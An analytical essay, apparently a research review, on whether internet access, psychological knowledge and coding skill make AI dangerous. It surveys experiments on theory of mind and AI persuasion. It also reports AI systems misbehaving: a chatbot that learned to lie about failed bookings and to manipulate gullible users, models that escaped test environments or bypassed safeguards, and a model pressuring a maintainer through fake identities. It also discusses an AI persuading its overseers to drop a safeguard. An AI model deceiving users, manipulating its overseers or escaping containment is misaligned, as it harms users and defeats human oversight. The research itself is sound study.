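Withdrawing internet access can't undo what an agent has already done. AISI had to work with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the people the agents had contacted. Nobody can recall an email once someone has read it, and a copy of a model on an outside computer would keep running after its developer closed the original connection.

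Withdrawing internet access also has continuing drawbacks. A test without the internet may underestimate what a human attacker could do with the same model, which is why AISI allowed access. Customers who have handed their email and shopping to an agent would have to do that work themselves again, and a company that withdrew the service alone would probably lose them to a competitor. These drawbacks grow as more people connect their accounts, so it would be easiest for developers to restrict agents' permission to act and spend before such agents become part of everyday life. Still allowing search would keep most of the gain in accuracy.

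## Whether knowledge of human psychology gives power to manipulate

Tegmark's warning about psychology covers three things that could help an agent decide what to write when it emails a stranger: textbook knowledge (such as the cognitive biases in Kahneman's book), theory of mind (inferring what a particular person thinks), and trial and error (trying many messages and keeping the ones that work).

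Kahneman's book describes anchoring, the tendency of the first number people hear to pull their later estimates towards it. A car dealer who has read it may open with a high price, but to know whether this will work on a particular customer, he has to judge whether she already knows what the car is worth. A website's owner can find the most profitable opening price by showing different prices to thousands of visitors, without knowing about anchoring or judging any individual visitor.

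Textbook knowledge is probably the least dangerous kind of psychological knowledge by itself. Anyone can buy Kahneman's book on cognitive biases, and salesmen and fraudsters exploited these biases long before psychologists named them. Textbook findings also describe averages, so a persuader can't tell from them what will move a particular engineer.

### Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief tasks, which ask what someone believes when the person answering knows that belief is false. In an example from Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside. To answer correctly that she believes it contains chocolate, a child has to set aside his own knowledge that it contains popcorn.

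Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks, which test whether a model can infer that a character believes something untrue. Each task came in eight versions, and in some of them the character's belief was correct, so a model that always assumed the character was wrong would fail. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, and GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent. Kosinski suggests that the ability may be a by-product of learning language, because people constantly write about characters who believe different things. If so, a model trained without any psychology books would still learn to infer beliefs.

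The earlier models failed when the stories were changed slightly. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman put popcorn in a transparent bag labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman compares this to a machine that answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails at 213 × 261. Such a machine has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, so he thinks this kind of failure should count for more than the average score.

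People don't always meet that standard either. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half the alterations. On a wider set of tests, GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding hints, irony and misdirection. It did worse at explaining a faux pas, such as a visitor insulting curtains that her friend has just bought. GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make clear whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly every time, so it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

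Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can handle most of Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and two other reasoning models on new versions that they could not have memorised. The models passed most of them but did badly on two kinds. In one, a character leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it to the top of a suitcase while he is out. He would see it as soon as he came back, but Claude treated the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would look on the chest.

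De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard for models because people solve them by picturing the scene. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) similarly found that older models often missed that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. In both cases, the models may understand beliefs well enough but misjudge what a person can see.

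Models that process images also have trouble accounting for what another person can see. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on following a director's instructions while ignoring objects the director can't see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models failed to account for the director's point of view on 78 per cent of trials, an error children tend to make. Reasoning helped several of them. On another test, about attributing intentions to moving triangles, the model that had performed like an adult on the first test performed more like autistic adults than typically developing ones. But *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 beat adults at written questions with six layers of beliefs about beliefs. Because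 results vary so much between tests, a single score for theory of mind would mean little.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Critics such as Pang, Pang and colleagues (*Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, 2025) want researchers to rule out simpler explanations for the models' success, such as learned associations. One way is to look inside a model.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They examined the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Using pairs of similar stories, they copied one head's output from the first story into the second and measured how much the model's answer changed. Some heads signaled that a character's belief no longer matched the world, and later heads used that signal to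 look up the answer.

Largely the same heads signalled when a photograph no longer matched the scene it showed, and when a copied list in Python code no longer matched the original. The copy keeps its old contents when the original changes, much as Sam would keep her old belief if someone swapped the contents of a bag behind her back. When the researchers added the signal from photograph stories to belief stories, it changed the model's answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had about three-quarters of that effect.

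Larger models may work differently, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that this one may have additional mechanisms for beliefs. But if the result holds more widely, a developer couldn't easily train a model to be good at code and bad at understanding people, because tracking variables and tracking beliefs are partly the same skill.

### Changing what someone believes

Answering questions about Sam is much easier than influencing her. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether models can use what they infer.

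In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play repeated games against programs that adapted to their moves. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 scored about as well as people in this game and better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4.1 did much worse than people until the researchers made it predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, which raised its average score from 18.5 to 27.8, level with people's. A test that leaves out the prediction step would underestimate what the model can do.

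Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. For example, to make a character called Olivia wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded at about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people, although people performed more consistently across settings.

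All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety. But the people in the study showed the same pattern, and Slater and colleagues note that creating a false belief requires controlling what a person doesn't see. Deception may just have been harder for the models, in which case more capable models will be better at it.

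Persuasion may not need much theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tries to get a target to choose the persuader's preferred policy out of three. The target lacks four facts. Learning two of them would lead it to choose that policy, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants before deciding what to reveal.

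The researchers used three kinds of target: a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric; people playing a role with assigned preferences; and people with their own preferences. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders won.

| Target | Could the persuader see the target's views? | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | No | 6% | 29% |
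| Program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | No | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Yes | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | No | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own views | Yes | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very poorly when it had to discover the target's views. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar weakness in the older o1-preview. But o3's untargeted approach worked on real people, who volunteered information and sometimes went along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

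People playing a role almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, so o3 was not winning by tricking them into bad decisions. The results for people with their own views are less certain, because the researchers had to exclude about two-thirds of the games. The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games.

The argument about psychology assumes that an AI would work out how to influence a particular person, but o3 could persuade people without doing much of that. However, o3 nearly always failed against the program, and an engineer ordered to keep a system locked may behave more like the program than like a volunteer choosing between policies. O3 dates from April 2025, and GPT-5's results in the other experiments suggest that newer models would do better.

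### What social media feeds learned

The social media feed, Tegmark's own example of the danger, learned by trial and error. A typical feed algorithm estimates how likely a user is to click on, reply to or share each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then records what the user does and corrects its estimates. It needs no concept of anger to learn that angry posts get replies, so keeping Kahneman's book away from it would have made no difference.

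In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark mostly blames competition. He says the companies wanted advertising money, and none could adopt a less creepy algorithm without losing revenue to the others. He also says the algorithms are creating ever more hatred. Experiments support part of this claim.

Feeds that rank posts by engagement promote hostility. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter in early 2023 with about 800 users. They compared the tweets the algorithm chose for each user with the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The political tweets the algorithm chose were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Users did not prefer them to the political tweets in the chronological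 feed.

The extra hostility does not necessarily change people. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 American election. For three months, more than 20,000 volunteers on Facebook, and a similar number on Instagram, had either a chronological feed or their usual one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarised they were. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment in which cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

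These studies provide weaker evidence that feeds are harmless than they first appear to. Facebook's chronological feed contained less abuse but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so different effects may have cancelled out. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithm used for comparison was milder than usual. Three months without an algorithm also may not reverse the effects of years with one.

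A later experiment changed only the position of hostile posts in the feed. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers estimate that such feelings normally take about three years to change that much among Americans.

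Tegmark is therefore right that these algorithms favour anger, and probably right that the anger has some effect on users. The experiments don't show that feeds caused most of the growth in political hatred, which began in the United States before Facebook existed. But the experiments would also miss some society-wide effects. For example, if politicians become angrier because anger spreads, that affects people in both groups of an experiment.

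### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can learn in the same way if its developer trains it on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on these ratings.

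The chatbot soon learned to manipulate users. In one setting, its travel-booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. In another, users asked it to support harmful desires, such as taking drugs or stealing. When users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on it. It encouraged them and gave almost everyone else sensible answers.

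Manipulation of susceptible users would be hard to catch. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random panel of 50 testers has about a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and abusive language. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove manipulative conversations from the training data worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

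Williams and colleagues planted the hints about which users were gullible, and real users may show their gullibility less clearly. But today's leading models are also far better than Llama-3-8B at noticing such hints.

A milder version of this has happened in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. This and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

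OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The public noticed within days because the model flattered so many people so openly. A model that manipulated only susceptible users, as in the experiment, could have stayed in use for much longer.

### Serving people without learning about them

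The main objection to withholding knowledge of people from a system is that it needs this knowledge to serve them. Russell's proposal, for example, requires a system to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Everyday help also requires inferences about people. Slater and colleagues describe an assistant that shows a user flight data so that she realises her friend's plane will be late, which it can only do by inferring what she currently believes. A system that couldn't make such inferences would be safer in one way, but worse at noticing that it had misunderstood an instruction or misled someone.

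The best reply is that social media feeds already learn preferences from behaviour. A click may mean that someone values a post or merely that he can't resist it, and rewarding an algorithm for clicks doesn't teach it the difference. Russell wants a machine that would distinguish the two, but companies have meanwhile been training systems on clicks and approval. On this view, developers should withhold knowledge of people from machines until they can build one that won't exploit it.

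Developers can make some progress by asking people what they want. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility. But it also tended to include more content from users' own political side, which is a drawback of relying on stated preferences.

The reply makes a good case against rewarding a system for the reactions of the people it influences, but a less convincing one against general knowledge of psychology. The feeds promoted anger without such knowledge. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, had been trained on plenty of text about people before the experiment and behaved well in almost every setting. It began to manipulate users when the researchers changed its reward.

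Information about individuals lies in between. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues could single out gullible users only because it had descriptions of them. In the games with people's own views, o3 persuaded 94 per cent of its targets when it had their survey answers and 43 per cent when it didn't, though Moore and colleagues warn that this difference disappears under looser rules for excluding games. A developer could therefore let a model learn how people think in general while limiting the information it keeps about each user. A chatbot can help a lonely user plan a budget without any information about her loneliness, but it needs that information to offer her emotional support, and she may be one of the users it could most easily manipulate.

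## What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, paid participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100, chat with an AI model for about ten minutes, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

Much of this work builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reports that GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Influential theories had suggested that evidence would do little to change such beliefs because they meet a psychological need. In the experiments, the model gave each person evidence against the particular theory that person believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point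 scale, and the effect remained two months later. The researchers corrected their data in September 2026, and the main results held for the 2,044 believers in the new analysis.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a model argue for one of the two leading candidates in conversations with voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each conversation lasted three to five exchanges. Voters' preferences moved more than they usually do after a campaign video. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and people may react differently in a real campaign.

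### What a few points mean for voters

The same average shift can result from very different changes. If 1,000 voters move 10 points towards a policy on average, all of them may have moved by 10 points, or 200 may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. The result of a vote depends on how many people cross from one side to the other, which the average does not show.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot, and found that the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points.

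If 1,000 people had such a conversation, about 210 more of them would vote for the side the chatbot argued for than if none had. That would turn a 600–400 defeat into a 610–390 victory if everyone voted immediately.

### AI against paid and professional persuaders

Studies disagree about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to context. Some early studies also compared AI with people who had little reason to try hard.

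*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people who were paid to steer quiz-takers towards a chosen answer, which was sometimes wrong. The quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuaders' answer 59.9 per cent of the time. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the quiz-takers' accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for people who took the quiz alone. Another model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people at misleading quiz-takers but not clearly more persuasive overall.

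AI has since out-persuaded much stronger opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. It also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

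AI has now outperformed trained people at persuasion in written conversation, contrary to part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But their prediction was about persuading people against their own interests, whereas these participants were rating policies and had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

### Facts and personal details

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

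Tegmark's warning about psychology suggests a different source of power, the AI's ability to work out what will move a particular person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared the two explanations in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. To personalise the conversations, they gave some models the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In other versions they also used nine facts about the person, such as age and political party, to train the model or choose its replies. The table shows how much further opinions moved after each change.

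| Change | Extra shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing an open model's replies with a second model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
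| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Asking the model to use facts increased its persuasiveness about five times as much as personalising the conversation did. Some techniques from psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Across all the versions tested, the number of factual claims explained 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion.

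An earlier experiment points the other way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a team led by Francesco Salvi had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing with it more were 81.7 per cent higher than in debates between people. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent. Without the information, the odds were 21.3 per cent higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

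The Salvi experiment had only 150 debates per condition, and its estimate for personalised GPT-4 ranges from 26 to 161 per cent. The larger study is better evidence about political opinions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such studies may conflict partly because researchers personalise messages in different ways. Personal information may also matter more in some tasks, such as the policy game described earlier, where the right fact to reveal depended on what the target already knew.

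The larger study also measured only the value of information that a model had about a person before the conversation began. Every model could still read the person's replies and answer their objections. This may explain some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message, although a conversation also has room for more facts. The results therefore show that a file on each user adds little to political persuasion, but they don't rule out that understanding the user helps.

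This is still a problem for Tegmark's rule, because a model that persuades by supplying many relevant facts needs knowledge of subjects like tax or immigration more than knowledge of cognitive biases. Removing every psychology book from its training data would probably leave most of its ability to persuade in place.

### The cost in accuracy

Models that made more factual claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. In the study of 19 models, 81 per cent of all claims were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

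The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Readers were also poor at noticing errors. In the contest with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could talk people into conspiracy theories about as easily as out of them. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

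Such safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. Hackenburg and colleagues used their second model to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to spread a false story could do the same without the instruction to be accurate.

### From opinions to actions

An AI trying to get past a guard would need her to do something, not just agree with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

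The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, although it raised signing by 16.2 points. The strategy that raised signing most, by 23.7 points, let the model combine all the techniques, including emotional appeals and asking for small commitments first. A comparison of only eight strategies could have missed a moderate link between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on actions.

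The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This makes the psychology argument more plausible in one respect, since an AI that fails to change the mind of an engineer who believes in a safeguard might still persuade one who already thinks it is excessive.

AI can also persuade people to give away small sums of money. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

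AI shopping assistants can influence choices without the customer noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an AI assistant promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent when an ordinary search engine gave those books better placement. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its purpose, fewer than 10 per cent of people detected the steering.

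People risked very little by taking any of these actions. Someone who picked the wrong e-book would lose an evening's reading. None of the experiments shows how quickly AI's influence falls as the stakes rise, for example when an engineer could lose her job for unlocking a protected system.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. The payment may matter less than it seems, because participants in the study of 19 models could stop after two exchanges but continued for seven on average. Still, few people choose to argue with a chatbot about public policy in their free time.

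Velez and colleagues tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other familiar features, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some users' views on basic income whenever it could bring the subject up naturally.

This hidden persuasion moved opinions about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. In the imaginary ballot, it gained 10 votes in 1,000, with an uncertainty range from 16 votes lost to 37 gained. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings, basic income never came up for 40 per cent of users in the hidden-persuasion group.

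Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about basic income in these conversations, versus 212 in the open one. Compared with the control group, users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

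A determined company might persuade users more effectively. The researchers deliberately kept the assistant subtle and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train it to persuade. But they chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid users to have at least ten conversations a week. An attempt to shift views on abortion would probably have had fewer opportunities and met more resistance.

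### How quickly the effects fade

Most effects shrink within months. In the study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the contest with debaters, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

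How long persuasion lasts matters more for some dangers than for others. A campaign to change a country's politics has to keep repeating its message because the effect fades. A fraudster needs the victim's agreement only until the money is transferred, and an AI system that persuades a guard to release it no longer needs the guard's agreement once it has copied itself to outside computers.

### Separating manipulation from good arguments

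A person who changes her mind after reading 37 relevant facts may have reasoned well, so a change of mind alone doesn't show manipulation. To look for manipulation directly, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in all their AI conversations but varied its other instructions. In one version, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they told it not to deceive people and did not mention those tactics.

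In conversations about public policy, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies and the second in 8.8 per cent, but the first did not change significantly more minds. The extra manipulation did have some additional effect on beliefs about investments and health supplements.

Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with smaller changes in belief, while disparaging other groups correlated with larger ones. These correlations may not be causal. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

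The experiments suggest that AI can persuade people without much obvious manipulation. But rational persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation when a model supplies facts faster than anyone can check them. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to question its claims than the debaters' short ones did. If so, some of what looks like rational persuasion works partly by overwhelming people's judgement.

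### Trusted assistants and people who oversee AI

Nearly all the conversations were between strangers, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive an assistant would be to someone who has relied on it for years. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), followed 992 people who asked AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how competent they thought it was, came mainly from repeated use rather than from the information it had about them. The study did not test whether the AI could then persuade them more easily.

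Repeated contact can also reduce an AI's influence. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its success rate fell by about a point with each question. People who had detected one of its false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards. In the eight-week experiment, users who had trusted the assistant at the start moved somewhat further than those who had not, but the difference could be due to chance.

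None of these experiments tested whether AI can persuade the people who oversee it to drop a safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a risk. In the closest real case, a software maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code in July despite pressure from the model's fake identities. An engineer guarding a system can consult colleagues and has good reason to be suspicious, but she may also read the model's reports all day and depend on them for much of what she knows about the model.

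Limiting the length and speed of a model's messages to its overseers might make it less persuasive. In an experiment, these limits removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters, although the AI still persuaded people as well as they did.

In a direct test, researchers could pay employees to protect a safeguard, then have an AI assistant the employees had worked with for months argue for an exception. The researchers would need to count how often employees gave in, because an average shift in opinion would hide rare failures. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, an AI that made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

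## Whether the arguments apply to systems that already have the capabilities

Tegmark's warnings were about what to give an AI, and developers have since given leading systems all three capabilities. Whether the warnings still matter depends on what he meant by a dangerous step. He could have meant at least four things:

- The capability is enough by itself. Once an AI can write code, disaster follows unless somebody intervenes.
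- The risk rises with the level of the capability, so weak coding is harmless but very strong coding is not.
- The capability is dangerous only in combination with others and with bad goals.
- Nobody can take the capability back afterwards.

### Comparing GPT-4 with an agent of 2026

GPT-4 is good evidence against the claim that a capability is enough by itself. By the spring of 2023, it could write programs, had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and could fetch web pages through a plugin. People asked it to build self-improving AI, without success. Agents of late 2026 are far more capable and have broken into real systems, but they have not caused the kind of disaster Tegmark feared.

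Tegmark probably didn't hold this view. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says GPT-4 is not what terrifies him and calls it "baby technology". He compares it to human babies raised by Neanderthals, who find them cute and don't foresee what they will grow into.

That comparison fits the claim that risk rises with the level of a capability. Since early 2024, the time horizons of leading models have grown from minutes to many hours. Some of the effects Tegmark predicted have appeared in that period. AI has very probably sped up AI research at Anthropic, and it has out-argued champion debaters.

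But this claim would fit almost any history unless someone says beforehand which level is dangerous. After each harmless model, a worried person can say that the next one will be dangerous. Capability thresholds help because they commit a company to a level in advance, and Anthropic has now reached one of its thresholds.

The claim about combinations is hard to test on GPT-4, which had all three capabilities only in a weak form. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project is a better test. The attack required coding skill to write the malicious code, internet access to submit it, and some understanding of people to invent identities and pressure a maintainer. But it doesn't seem to have required a bad goal, since AISI thinks the model was just trying to finish its exercise.

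Self-improvement depends much less on a combination, because a company can use a model's coding skill for research even if the model lacks the other two capabilities and has no goal beyond its assigned work.

The claim that nobody can take back a capability was false of GPT-4 in one sense, because OpenAI kept the weights and could switch the model off. But OpenAI could not stop rivals from building similar models. The same is true of the best closed models today. A harmless capability that nobody can take back is still harmless, but irreversibility becomes a problem if people can later make the model more capable. A better scaffold, for example, can do this without changing the weights.

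### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

More than three and a half years have passed since Tegmark's interview. Suppose someone in April 2023 thought two views equally likely. If the capabilities were enough by themselves, she expected a 50 per cent chance of disaster by now. If the risk rose with their level, she expected only 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

She has since seen no disaster. The chance of that was 50 per cent if the capabilities are enough by themselves and 98 per cent if risk rises with level. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first view falls to 50 ÷ (50 + 98), or about 34 per cent, and the probability of the second rises to about 66 per cent.

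How much she should change her view depends on how confidently she had expected disaster. If she had put the chance of disaster at 95 per cent instead of 50, the probability of the more alarming view would now be down to about 5 per cent. Someone who had expected disaster eventually, without saying when, would hardly need to change their view.

The absence of a disaster so far is very weak evidence about stronger systems. Suppose someone starts with equal odds on two views. The first is that risk rises with the level of capability, which implied a 2 per cent chance of disaster by now. The second is that these capabilities never lead to disaster. Having seen no disaster, she should lower the first view to 49.5 per cent and raise the second to 50.5 per cent. The shift is small because the two views differ mainly over systems that nobody has built yet.

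For most of those years, the models were also much weaker. Anthropic wrote its safety document for Mythos 5.2 only in November 2026, so people have very little experience with models at that level.

Near misses are more informative. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

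Suppose such incidents were 60 per cent likely if risk rises with capability level, and 20 per cent likely if disaster never comes. The near-equal odds would then shift to about 75 per cent for the first view and 25 per cent for the second. A sceptic could fairly reply that new technology always has accidents and that people caught these in time. If she thought the incidents equally likely on both views, they would not change her odds.

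### Filtering the training data

If risk rises with capability level, being able to remove a capability would help. The most thorough way is to train a new model without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions about similar biology as a stand-in.

The researchers searched the training documents for a list of warning terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents passed this check. The stricter filter removed the rest, between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a milder filter used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that had failed the check. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining documents.

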